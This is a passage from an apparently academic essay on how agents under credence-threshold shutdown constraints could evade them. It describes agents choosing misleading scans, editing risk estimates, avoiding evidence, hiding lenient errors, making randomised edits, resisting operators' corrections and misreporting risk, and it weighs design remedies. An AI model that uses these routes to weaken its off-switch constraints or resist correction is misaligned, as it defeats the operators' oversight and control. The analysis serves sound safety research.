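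If the agent can also choose which test to run, it can do much better. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this kind of choice using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half, and 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses how to investigate, but he must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would convict 30 percent of defendants. If he instead picks one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent, the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is exactly one half. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants without any mistake in her reasoning.

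A constrained agent can play both parts. Suppose its credence that A would disable the off-switch is 0.02, so the threshold forbids A. The agent looks for a scan that never raises a false alarm but misses just under half of the real dangers. About 99 percent of the time, this scan finds nothing and the agent's credence falls to exactly 0.01, so it can do A. In the remaining 1 percent, the agent learns that A would certainly disable the off-switch, and does B. With the scan, its expected value is about 99.6, compared with 60 without it.

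A perfect scan would be worth slightly less to the agent, 99.2, because it would find the danger in all of the 2 percent of cases where it exists. (Imperfect information also beats perfect information in Blau's example, although both do harm there.) The difference is much bigger for the operators, because the poor scan leaves a risk of nearly 1 percent to the off-switch, while the perfect one leaves only whatever risk B carries. The agent gives up only 0.4 by using the better scan, so a rule that it must use the best one available would sacrifice very little.

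### Why correct updating limits the damage

There is a ceiling on what an agent can achieve by choosing its evidence. Let s stand for everything the agent might learn before it acts, and let p(s) be its credence, after learning s, that the act it then chooses would cause interference. The act-time check allows the act only if p(s) ≤ ε. Before the agent has learned anything, the probability that it will act and interfere is the sum of P(s) × p(s) over every s after which it acts. Each p(s) in that sum is at most ε, so

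P(act and interfere) ≤ ε × P(act) ≤ ε.

With the poor scan, the left side is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The bound holds however many tests the agent runs and whenever it decides to stop, because a series of tests with a stopping rule is equivalent to one complicated test. It also holds if the agent chooses among many acts after seeing the results.

A whole-plan check therefore adds nothing in a single decision of this kind, because any plan that consists of gathering evidence, updating correctly and obeying the act-time check will pass it. The check that blocked a reliable rewrite of the agent's beliefs does not stop the agent from choosing a convenient scan.

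Distortion has no such limit. The agent that lowered its risk estimate from 0.05 to 0.01 ran a 5 percent risk, and it could have lowered an estimate of 0.5 just as easily. Motivated reasoning also escapes the limit, because the agent doesn't allow for its one-sided search. If it updated correctly, most of the reassuring reasons it found would hardly change its estimate.

The bound still gives only limited protection. Selective inquiry lets an agent treat the limit as a target and bring a risk that could have been near zero up to almost ε. The bound also covers only one decision, and risk still adds up over many, as it did over the hundred restarts. It relies on the agent's own probabilities, so if the starting credence of 0.02 was too low, the real risk can exceed the limit even if the agent updates perfectly.

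### How a search finds the agent's mistakes

Real agents misjudge risks, and even errors with no motive behind them loosen a threshold if the agent has many acts to choose from.

Suppose the agent comes up with 30 ways to repair the cluster, and each carries a true risk of 0.02 to the off-switch. Its risk estimates are noisy, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of falling below the 0.01 threshold. The chance that at least one act passes is then 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent, and any act that passes has twice the permitted risk.

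James Smith and Robert Winkler named this kind of effect the *optimiser's curse* in a 2006 paper. They showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because that option's estimate tends to be too high. If three options are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average. When a constraint sets a threshold, the same selection favours errors that bring a dangerous act under the limit.

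Mixing in safe acts helps less than one might hope. Suppose an agent has 20 safe repairs that always pass and 10 risky ones with the error rate above. Each risky repair is worth more than any safe one because it takes a shortcut. On average, 20 safe repairs and one risky repair pass. But the agent takes the most valuable repair that passes, so it chooses a risky one about 65 percent of the time.

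These figures depend on the errors being independent. If the same overlooked fact affects all 30 estimates, they will tend to pass or fail together, and the chance that any passes could be as low as 10 percent. But an agent built on a language model may give different estimates for the same act when it is described differently. Thirty wordings of one restart could then give the agent thirty chances at a low estimate, and an agent that redrafts its plan until it passes would be searching for a low estimate without meaning to.

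Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and pulling it towards the typical value for options of that sort. An agent that knew the typical risk of repairs like these was 2 percent, and how noisy its estimates were, would raise every low estimate towards 2 percent, and none of the 30 would pass. This restores correct updating and therefore the bound. But it requires a good estimate of the typical risk, which is hard to get for an event that almost never happens.

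### Which errors survive

Errors that overstate the risk are also much easier to notice than errors that understate it. If the agent's risk script gives figures that are too high, the agent keeps turning down safe restarts and loses 40 each time. Repairs take too long, somebody complains, and an engineer looks at the script. If the figures are too low, repairs go quickly and nobody has a reason to look. With a real risk of 2 percent, it takes 50 restarts on average for one to disable the off-switch, and there is a 36 percent chance that none of the first 50 does. Once a restart has disabled the switch, the damage may stay hidden until someone tries to use it.

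Suppose mistakes enter the script equally often in both directions, but engineers fix the strict ones after about 5 decisions and the lenient ones after about 50. At any time, roughly ten out of eleven uncorrected mistakes will be lenient. Nobody chose this imbalance, and the agent may not have noticed it. An agent that has noticed a lenient mistake can leave it alone, and the usual complaints won't force it to fix the mistake.

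Overcautious errors may instead last longer than permissive ones. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple model that an agent which never tries an act learns nothing about its risk, so any belief it holds about that risk can last indefinitely. An agent that wrongly thinks restarting servers is dangerous would avoid doing it and never find out, while one that wrongly thinks it is safe would restart them and learn from the accidents.

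Which effect is stronger depends on where the corrections come from. An agent will probably grow too cautious if it learns only from its own attempts and accidents are frequent and obvious. Lenient errors seem more likely to last when the risk is interference with an off-switch, because such interference is rare and easy to miss, while the people waiting for repairs notice excessive caution.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

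Experience corrects an agent's mistake only if the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. *Epistemic Traps* models agents that never consider the true state of the world. It draws on a theory that the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo developed for people who learn with a wrong model of the world. The agent's actions produce data, the agent adopts the hypothesis that best fits them, and it then does what is best according to that hypothesis. A behaviour is stable if the data it produces lead the agent to keep doing it.

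In the part of the model that deals with deception, an agent repeatedly chooses between an honest act worth 10 and a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails. Deception pays as long as the chance of failure is below

(100 − 10) / (100 − (−100)) = 0.45.

The agent considers only chances of deception failing that lie within some range. As it gains experience, its belief settles on the value in that range closest to the true chance. If the range runs from 0 to 0.1 and the true chance is 0.9, the belief settles at 0.1, and the agent goes on deceiving however often it fails. If the whole range lies above 0.45, the agent is always honest, even when deception is safe. If the range includes values on both sides of 0.45, honesty can be stable, but only because an honest agent never tests its belief.

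The figure of 0.45 comes from a tradeoff between gains and losses, but a credence threshold works the same way in this respect. Suppose the server agent's risk script has no hypothesis in which the off-switch shares a machine with the failing cluster, so it never returns an estimate above 0.9 percent. The agent could disable the switch repeatedly, raise its estimate after each accident as far as the script allows, and still stay under a 1 percent limit. The threshold would never stop the agent, so it would have nothing to gain from rewriting its beliefs.

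Xu and colleagues tested the deception model on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each played 50 rounds of a game with the payoffs above, choosing whether to exploit a security hole or report it, and saw the results of its last ten rounds. They varied the true chance of failure from 0 to 1 and ran every setting ten times. Models with the overconfident range exploited the hole nearly every time, even when exploiting it always failed, while those with the pessimistic range almost never did, even when it never failed. Models with a range of 0.1 to 0.6 fell in between, and exploited the hole less often as the true chance of failure rose.

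This is weak evidence that agents get trapped on their own, because the researchers put the beliefs into the prompt. They told the overconfident models that the risk was under 10 percent and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so a model that ignored its failures was following instructions. They told the pessimistic models to treat safety as their highest priority, which could explain those models' behaviour without any belief about risk.

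In a second experiment, the models formed their own beliefs. A user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model could agree or correct the user. It then received a satisfaction score of 1 (success) or 0, and the researchers set the success rate for each answer separately. The theory assumes that the model confuses agreement with satisfaction, so that if agreeing succeeds with probability θ, it expects correcting to succeed with probability 1 − θ. Suppose agreeing actually succeeds 60 percent of the time and correcting 90 percent. A model that always agrees succeeds 60 percent of the time, so it expects correcting to succeed only 40 percent of the time and keeps agreeing. The theory therefore predicts that models can settle into either answer when both succeed more than half the time, and keep switching when both succeed less than half the time.

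Results from all six models broadly fitted these predictions. The share of agreeing answers varied widely when both rates were high, and the models switched most often when both were low. But a model that repeated its answer after a success and changed it after a failure would behave in much the same way, without holding any belief about satisfaction. The mathematics of the trap is sound, though it remains open whether language models fall into it for the reason the theory gives.

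Xu and colleagues propose building agents that can't form dangerously optimistic beliefs, for instance by giving them a risk module whose estimates never fall below a set minimum. Under a credence threshold of ε, a minimum above ε bans the act outright. That may be the right choice for a few acts, but not for everything the agent does.

### Can selection favour self-deception?

Lenient errors can come from chance, neglect or a badly built model, but they could also spread because the agents that have them do better. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will tend to favour agents with weaker constraints. In a scenario he presents as speculative, companies give their agents rules such as "don't break the law", and some less careful companies weaken this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the weaker rule have more options and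 so get better results. Other companies copy them, and over many generations the stricter agents disappear.

In Hendrycks's example, competition acts on the rule, but it can act on beliefs in a similar way. Suppose a company compares two versions of the server agent, both under the same 1 percent limit. In one job out of ten, the evidence supports a 5 percent risk from A. The careful version does B in those jobs and averages 96 per job overall. The other version underestimates the risk, always does A, and averages 100. If the company notices half of the resulting accidents and subtracts a penalty for each one it notices, the careful version scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 1,600. With a smaller penalty, the company picks the agent with the less accurate beliefs, although neither agent deliberately deceived itself.

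An agent that knew the risk was 5 percent but reported 0.9 percent would score just as well as one that believed the lower figure. Inspection could favour the self-deceived agent over the liar. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people evolved to deceive themselves because those who believe their own story show no sign of lying and so deceive others better. If developers read an agent's reasoning and discard any version that writes down one risk and reports another, they remove the liars and keep the versions that sincerely believe the risk is 0.9 percent.

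The argument has several weak points. False beliefs can also worsen an agent's other decisions, as with the skipped backups, and that hurts it in competition. Selection needs many rounds and differences that persist from one version to the next, and developers can test for lenient estimates and train them away. Trivers's theory is disputed even as an account of people, and developers can examine an agent's workings far more closely than people can examine each other's.

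The most serious doubt is that competition might loosen the rule itself instead of distorting beliefs. A company that can raise the limit from 1 percent to 5 gets the same repairs more easily and without false beliefs, which is closer to what Hendrycks describes. Selection for self-deception becomes plausible mainly where the limit is fixed, for example by a regulator, and only the estimate can vary.

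## Rules for belief change that would remove the incentive

An agent that can edit its own risk estimate need not have an incentive to do so. Designers can change how the agent judges its future self or restrict which belief changes it may cause. Researchers have proved results about several such designs, but most of the proofs concern agents that might corrupt their goals or rewards, and not all of them carry over to constraints based on a credence threshold.

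### Judging the future by present standards

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that can rewrite itself at every step. Each action combines an act in the world with a choice of the policy (the rule for choosing acts) that the agent will follow from the next step on. In a variant, the agent chooses its next utility function, which scores each moment from 0 to 1.

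The results depend on how the agent evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then, so its best plan is to adopt a utility function that gives everything the highest score. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. It is indifferent to modifying itself and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its modified self would act. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to 1. The realistic version does not use the bug, because it predicts that it would stop trying to win.

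Let Q(h, a) be the value of doing a after history h, as the realistic agent scores it with its original utility function. If its first policy π₁ is optimal, then every policy πₜ it later adopts satisfies

Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

for every history h that it actually reaches. The agent may still modify itself, but its new policy does just as well by the original standard. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a policy that would choose a worse act after some observation. Every observation has some chance of occurring, so adopting that policy would lower the agent's expected value, and an optimal agent won't adopt it.

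The proof assumes *modification independence*: utility and beliefs about future observations depend only on what the agent does and sees in the world, not on how it has modified itself. Designers therefore don't need to punish self-modification, which is useful because some modifications, such as faster code, are harmless. But the proof doesn't cover an agent that loses 50 units of utility whenever it acts with a credence above 0.01, because that agent's utility depends on the credence it holds at the time. It can avoid the loss by editing that credence.

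With a credence threshold, the analogy fails even when the utility function meets this assumption. In the theorem, the original agent and the modified one choose from the same acts, so no new policy can beat an optimal old one. Under an act-time check, the acts available tomorrow depend on tomorrow's credences. The server agent can't restart the cluster under its present policy, but it can after editing the risk file. The edit can appeal even to a perfectly realistic agent, because such an agent correctly predicts the restart and values it by its present utility function.

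The analogy holds again if permission also depends on the agent's current credences, as it does under a whole-plan check. But that check still permits some unreliable edits, as the example of acts A and B showed, and it doesn't prevent the avoidance of evidence or correct the agent's existing errors.

The theorem also needs a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model for agents that make small mistakes. Let γ be the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies the value of anything one step later, and let d be the most by which its choices can fall short of the best. After t steps in which it could modify itself, its loss can be as high as

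d / γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

The loss grows because of discounting. A disaster far in the future counts for little when valued from the first step, so a policy that leads to one can still be within d of the best. If γ is 0.99, the agent can gain at most 100. With d at 0.01, the possible loss grows tenfold about every 229 steps and reaches that maximum after about 920.

Errors in belief do not compound in this way. For an agent that optimises perfectly but whose predictions may be off by up to d, the worst loss is

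2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − d)),

whatever the time. The agent goes on doing what is best by its nearly correct picture of the world, and it rejects modifications that look harmful in that picture. But a stable loss can still be a large one. With γ at 0.99 and d at 0.001, the formula gives 18 out of 100.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent does so badly. But these cases are a reason not to rely on a constrained agent's good judgement alone. An agent that slightly misjudges its plans might accept a small change to how it handles evidence, and then judge the next change by the altered standard.

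### Rewards that depend on beliefs

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world, to stop agents from faking what they observe. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, who were out of sight and silent while he wrote. He judged from his mental model of them that they were reasonably happy, and because he cared about them, he had a reason to avoid delusions that would distort the model.

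This protects the senses, but the agent might now interfere with the model. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, analyse agents whose reward function takes as input a *belief state*, a summary of what the agent has learned so far. One model might represent 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models but kept the same reward function, it would start pursuing the opposite goal. Ordinary training can cause such a switch as easily as tampering can.

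They compare two ways of planning for this. An agent can *consider* how changes to its model would affect its later choices. Their Claim 8 is that such an agent may have a reason to preserve its model. It is only "may" because the causal diagrams behind the claim can rule out a motive but can't establish one. An agent can instead *ignore* such changes and choose each act as if its present model would choose all the later ones. Their Claim 9 is that this agent has no reason to influence its future model. Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's acts.

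The ignoring design carries over easily to a credence threshold. When the server agent considers editing its risk file, it plans as if its present credence of 0.05 will still apply afterwards. It therefore expects the threshold to forbid the restart either way, and the edit would only lower its reward by 1. The considering design needs an addition, because that agent wants the restart and foresees that its edited self would carry it out. It has a reason to leave the file alone only if its reward also counts what its present model judges to be violations.

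The motive that stops an agent from tampering with its model can also make it obstruct repairs. Suppose the agent's model puts the risk of a restart at 0.8 percent, and the operators find that the logs support 5 percent and prepare a corrected model. Under the agent's current model, the correction would forbid acceptable restarts and lose 40 each time, so the agent has a reason to delay it. The agent may also resist a correction that lowers the estimate, because it would expect its later self to commit what it now regards as violations. In the 2016 analysis, realistic agents have the same problem with their goals and resist attempts to correct a badly specified utility function.

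An ignoring agent doesn't resist correction, but it doesn't protect its model from damage. Suppose it can save memory worth 1 by summarising its notes, and the summary would leave out a warning about older machines. The agent counts the 1 but ignores how it will act without the warning. The "ignorant" agent faced the same risk of accidental damage. In discussing changes to a reward function, Everitt and colleagues present the choice between the two designs as one between protection from accidents and openness to correction. For an off-switch, openness seems more important, because operators can keep backups of a risk file but may not be able to correct an agent that resists them.

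Both claims assume that the agent's estimate is private, which is doubtful for agents built on language models. If operators see the estimate on a dashboard and give the agent more access whenever it is below 1 percent, the estimate affects the world directly. Even an ignoring agent then gains by lowering it. Notes shared among several agents could have the same effect.

### Keeping the expected credence fixed

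Another approach is to forbid acts that would change the agent's beliefs in a predictable direction. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) applies this to an agent that learns the true utility function from a reward sensor it could tamper with. The agent has two probability distributions, where B(r|s) is its credence that the sensor will report reward r in state s, and C(r|s) is its credence that r is the true utility of s. The two agree when the sensor is accurate. If the agent has jammed the sensor so that it always reports 1, B(1|s) is near 1, while C(1|s) is usually much lower.

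An act is *consistency-preserving* if B(r|s) = C(r|s) for every reward r, in every state s that the act might lead to. The agent may choose only such acts. Let C(u) be its credence that u is the true utility function. The credence in u that it expects to have after seeing the reward is

Σᵣ B(r|s) C(u|s,r) = Σᵣ B(r|s) C(u) C(r|s,u) / C(r|s) = Σᵣ C(u) C(r|s,u) = C(u).

The first step is Bayes' rule, the second cancels B(r|s) against C(r|s), and the last holds because the probabilities of all the rewards add up to 1. The agent can still learn from the reward it sees, but it can't expect in advance to move its credence in a direction it likes. Their Theorem 14 follows at once. The value of an act a becomes

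V(a) = Σ B(s|a) C(u) u(s), summed over s and u.

The observed reward r has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by faking it.

Suppose a chess agent has a credence of 2/3 that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 that it is worth 1, while a neutral result is worth 0 in both cases. Without the restriction, the agent prefers to lose on purpose with its sensor jammed at 1. It values this plan at 1 because the fake reward would make it certain that losing is good. With the restriction, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral result. Everitt and Hutter also ran a simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward maximiser always jammed its sensor, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with an undistorted sensor. Their proof covers one action followed by one reward, and they leave longer sequences as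 an open question.

For the server agent, let p be its credence that a restart would disable the off-switch, and p′ the credence it will have later. The corresponding rule permits an act x only if

E[p′ | x] = p.

Editing the credence from 0.05 to 0.01 breaks this rule. The edit that works only 15 percent of the time passed both earlier checks, but it also breaks this rule because it lowers the expected credence from 0.05 to 0.15 × 0.01 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.044.

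But the agent could satisfy the rule with a random edit. Suppose it writes 0.01 in the file with probability 0.8 and 0.21 with probability 0.2, so the average is exactly 0.05. Four times out of five, the agent can then restart the cluster, though the real risk is 5 percent. The edit is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 − 1 = 91 to the agent. To rule this out, designers need a condition on each credence the agent might adopt, as well as on the average.

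### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed such a condition in 1984. His *reflection principle* is

P(H | P_new(H) = r) = r.

An agent's present credence in a claim H, supposing that it will later have credence r in H, should be r. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs describes following this principle as treating one's future self as an expert, and gives the condition on averages as a rough version of it. The random edit violates the principle because the agent's present credence is still 0.05 on the supposition that the file will read 0.01.

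Van Fraassen meant this as a requirement on what a rational person believes, and according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers find it implausible. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, gives the example of a man who knows that after ten drinks he will feel sure he can drive safely. If he is certain he will have the ten drinks, the principle requires him to be sure now that he can drive safely after them.

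Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates the principle will accept bets that add up to a certain loss. Suppose the man has an even chance of drinking tonight. A bookmaker offers him a bet in which he wins 2 if he drinks and can't drive safely, loses 2 if he drinks and can, and loses 1 if he doesn't drink. He expects to gain 0.5, so he accepts. If he drinks, the bookmaker offers him a second bet, in which he wins 1 if he can drive safely and loses 3 if he can't. He is drunk by then and accepts that too, so he loses 1 overall whatever happens. Maher answers that a man who sees the second bet coming will refuse the first. Van Fraassen (1995) later used an argument that does not rely on bets to respond to cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement.

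Maher draws a more useful distinction for a designer, between foreseeing a change of belief that violates the principle, which isn't irrational, and causing one, which usually is. He proves that, under certain conditions, an act that leads to such a change can't have a higher expected value than one that doesn't. One of the conditions is that neither act changes which options are available later. As with Good's theorem, a credence threshold breaks this condition, so the server agent can gain by distorting its beliefs. In Maher's own exception, which has the same structure, a superior being gives eternal bliss to everyone who is certain that pigs can fly, so it makes sense to take a drug that causes that certainty.

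Designers would therefore have to impose reflection as a rule, by forbidding any act that the agent expects to give it a credence it doesn't now endorse. A strict rule would sometimes deprive the agent of useful information, because it would stop the agent from consulting any good source that it expects to trust too much. Maher imagines a 90 percent chance that a man called Persi knows how a coin will land, and a listener who would become certain of whatever Persi told him. Talking to Persi violates reflection. But if a correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, talking to him is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70, while the listener would not bet without talking to him.

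Both the rule on averages and the reflection principle handle errors the agent already has even worse, because they compare later credences with present ones and so treat the present ones as correct. Suppose the agent acts on a risk script that returns 0.5 percent and knows that repairing the script would raise the figure to 5 percent. The repair would shift its credence in a predictable direction, so either rule forbids it. The designers could exempt repairs by operators, or have the agent defer to the operators' figure as the expert's instead of to its own future credence. The agent would then accept a correction when it arrived, although it could still prefer not to hear it.

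### Learning that the agent cannot steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formally distinguishes the condition on averages from a stronger one. It studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In its example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

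A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the reward function it expects to learn, whatever it does. Its expectations then form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals the present one. A process is *uninfluenceable* if it can be written as

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over μ,

where R is a reward function, h is what the agent has done and seen, and μ is a complete description of its environment. The environment then settles which reward function is right, and the agent can only find out which environment it is in.

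If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the child expects the same even odds whichever parent it asks. The process is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its career by deciding which parent to ask.

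Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can abuse an unriggable process that it can still influence. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The reward is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the change because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The random edit to the risk file is also possible because the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable.

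Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the child on a small grid. In one setting, both parents were certain to say "doctor". The agent could predict this, but its learning rule counted only answers it had received. So it asked neither parent, stayed undecided and went for the banker's money, for a nominal value of 4.9 but a value of −0.1 under the correct reward function. A server agent that leaves a warning unread behaves in much the same way if its threshold depends only on what it has read.

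One remedy is to define the agent's goal with a counterfactual. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing this if its goal is instead to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on, because its actions can't change what would have been written in that case.

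A designer could apply the threshold to the credence the agent would have reached through a fixed inquiry, such as opening the inventory, running the best available scan and editing nothing. The agent could then no longer change its permissions by skipping the scan or choosing a worse one, so this is the first of these conditions to deal with selective inquiry. However, the agent has to estimate the result of a scan it hasn't run, and its estimate could be optimistic. Requiring the agent to run the scan would be easier and safer wherever the scan takes little time or computation. Any mistake in the fixed inquiry would remain, and letting people correct it during operation brings back some risk of manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

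### Basing permission on the evidence

The threshold could also leave the agent's credence out altogether. Let E be everything the agent has observed, and P₀ a fixed starting distribution. The rule would forbid an act a whenever

P₀(interference | a, E) > ε.

Editing the risk file changes what the agent believes, but not what it may do. Searching only for reassuring reasons doesn't loosen its constraints either, because E also includes the unfavourable evidence. If the agent has read that its script misses older machines, E includes that too, so it counts under the rule whether or not anyone fixes the script.

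Everitt and colleagues describe a similar option, computing rewards from the full history of the agent's actions and observations. A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a reward function based on the history can do anything that one based on beliefs can. The history would also show that the agent had edited a file. But a full history may be very long, and someone still has to write a function that interprets it correctly.

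Somebody also has to decide what the evidence supports. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 5 percent that the off-switch runs on the cluster, and a scan with no false alarms finds nothing. If the scan misses 10 percent of real cases, the remaining risk is

0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5 percent,

and the agent may restart the cluster. If the scan misses 30 percent, the risk is about 1.6 percent, and the agent may not. The answer changes at a miss rate of about 19 percent, so whoever sets the miss rate decides whether the restart goes ahead.

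Everitt and colleagues run into the same difficulty with *direct learning*, in which the agent treats its true reward function as a hidden fact and the user's instructions as evidence about it. Under assumptions like those for the belief-based designs, this agent's only possible reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. But its conclusions depend heavily on the starting probabilities and on the *likelihood*, the probability of each instruction under each possible reward function. Because the agent never observes the true reward, it can't learn the likelihood from data, so the designers have to specify it. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Interference is easy to miss and poses a similar problem.

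If the agent sets these numbers itself, it still has an incentive to distort them, now by underestimating the miss rate. The designers could set the numbers in advance, where the agent can't alter them, but those numbers may not fit a machine that nobody had anticipated. An outside auditor can look at the particular case, but may be slow and sees only what the agent recorded, and two auditors may disagree about the same logs. Fixed numbers seem good enough for routine restarts far below the limit. An auditor is worth the delay when the estimate is close to the limit and the agent has a lot to gain.

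An agent can still inquire selectively, because it can keep a file out of E by not looking at it. Designers could extend E to include whatever the agent could have learned with little effort, much as negligence law holds people to what they should have known. Deciding what counts as little effort will sometimes be hard, but opening an inventory clearly does.

### Self-trust with limited computing power

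Most of these rules are easiest to state for an agent that sees every implication of its evidence at once. Real agents also change their minds by thinking. Maher counts it as learning when someone who doesn't know the square root of 289 settles on a number after enough thought, without any new observation. Spohn (2023) limits his statement of the reflection principle to empirical claims, because he thinks his methods don't suit formal subjects such as mathematics. Agents built on language models often revise an estimate by writing out more reasoning, so a rule for them has to cover this kind of change.

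Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction* (2016), describe a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it proves more theorems and computes for longer. Let 𝔼ₙ be its expectation on day n, let f(n) be some later day, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be a sequence of quantities it is estimating. They prove that

𝔼ₙ(Xₙ) − 𝔼ₙ(𝔼_f(n)(Xₙ)) → 0 as n grows.

In the long run, the reasoner's current expectations match what it expects its later expectations to be. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as the reasoner not expecting its future beliefs to be wrong, on net, in any particular direction. A further theorem resembles the reflection principle: the reasoner's present credence in a claim, conditional on its later credence being above p, is at least roughly p.

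These results show that a reasoner with limited computing power can have good reason to trust its future self, but they give a constrained agent little protection. They hold only in the limit, so the two expectations can be far apart on any finite number of days, including the day the agent restarts the cluster. The self-trust theorem also has limited precision and blurs the boundary at p, whereas a credence threshold is sharp.

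The trust also applies only to future beliefs that the same procedure produces without interference, so it doesn't extend to a figure that somebody has edited. It doesn't cover an agent that chooses which arguments to consider and stops when it likes the answer, because a logical inductor doesn't choose the order in which it receives proofs.

The table sets each condition against the four routes, assuming that the agent follows the condition and that its assumptions hold.

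| Condition | Rewriting a belief | Motivated reasoning | Selective inquiry | Leaving a known error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present values and credences applied to the whole plan | Stops reliable rewrites | Stops it only if planned | Open | Open |
| Agent considers changes to its model, and its reward counts violations | No motive | No motive to plan it | Open | Open, and may resist repair |
| Agent ignores changes to its model | No motive, but accidents possible | Open if unplanned | Open | Open, but accepts repair |
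| Expected credence stays fixed | Stops all but random edits | Stops it if foreseen | Open | Open, and may forbid repair |
| Reflection as a rule | Stops it | Stops it if foreseen | Open | Open, and may forbid repair |
| Credence from a fixed inquiry | No benefit | Open if the agent estimates the result | Closed if the agent runs the inquiry | Open if the inquiry contains the error |
| Evidence decides, with an independent judge | No benefit | No benefit | Open, unless cheap evidence counts | Closed if the judge sees the evidence |
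| Self-trust of a logical inductor | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Fades only in the limit |

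## How much shutdown designs rely on the agent's own estimates

If an agent gains nothing from a wrong estimate, designers don't need rules for how it changes its beliefs. Proposed designs for agents that accept shutdown differ greatly in what an agent could gain by getting a probability wrong.

### Rounding small risks to zero

Barrington's absolutist agent has a lot to gain from distorting its own estimates, because it rounds the expected weight of each act's violations to the nearest multiple of n, prefers the act with the smallest rounded weight, and breaks ties by expected value.

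Suppose again that disabling the off-switch has weight 1 and n is 0.02. If the agent's credence that restarting the failing cluster would disable the off-switch is 1.1 percent, the restart's expected weight rounds to 0.02, so the agent moves the work to spare machines. If its credence is 0.9 percent, both options round to zero, and the agent chooses the restart, which is worth 40 more.

A plain threshold has one such cutoff, but rounding creates others at 3 percent, 5 percent and so on. These matter when every act is risky. If the restart carries a risk of 3.1 percent and moving the work 2.9 percent, the agent moves the work, but it would restart if its estimate for the restart fell to 2.99 percent. Barrington accepts this because an agent that always took the smallest risk would give up any benefit, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk.

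He rounds expected weights instead of probabilities so that a small risk to a billion people counts for more than the same risk to one person. The agent can therefore distort the weight as well. At a credence of 5 percent, it might decide that the off-switch would be down only briefly and that a brief outage has a weight of 0.15. The expected weight is then 0.0075, which rounds to zero. An auditor who checked only the agent's probabilities would find nothing wrong.

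One of Barrington's examples also gives an agent a reason to stay ignorant. Ronnie aims a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber and knows that exactly one is loaded. If the loaded chamber is Chamber 1, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but not pulling it lets many other people die. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger only frightens her. Barrington stipulates that a 1 percent risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so Ronnie should pull. But if Ronnie knew which chamber was loaded, he shouldn't pull in either case, because he must not knowingly kill Amber and has no reason to frighten her.

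Barrington thinks an absolutist can accept this result, but it gives Ronnie a reason not to look in the chamber. If 1,000 other people are at risk, he expects 0.01 deaths if he pulls the trigger without looking and 10 if he looks first. Not looking reduces expected deaths in this case, but the same rule gives the server agent a reason not to open its inventory.

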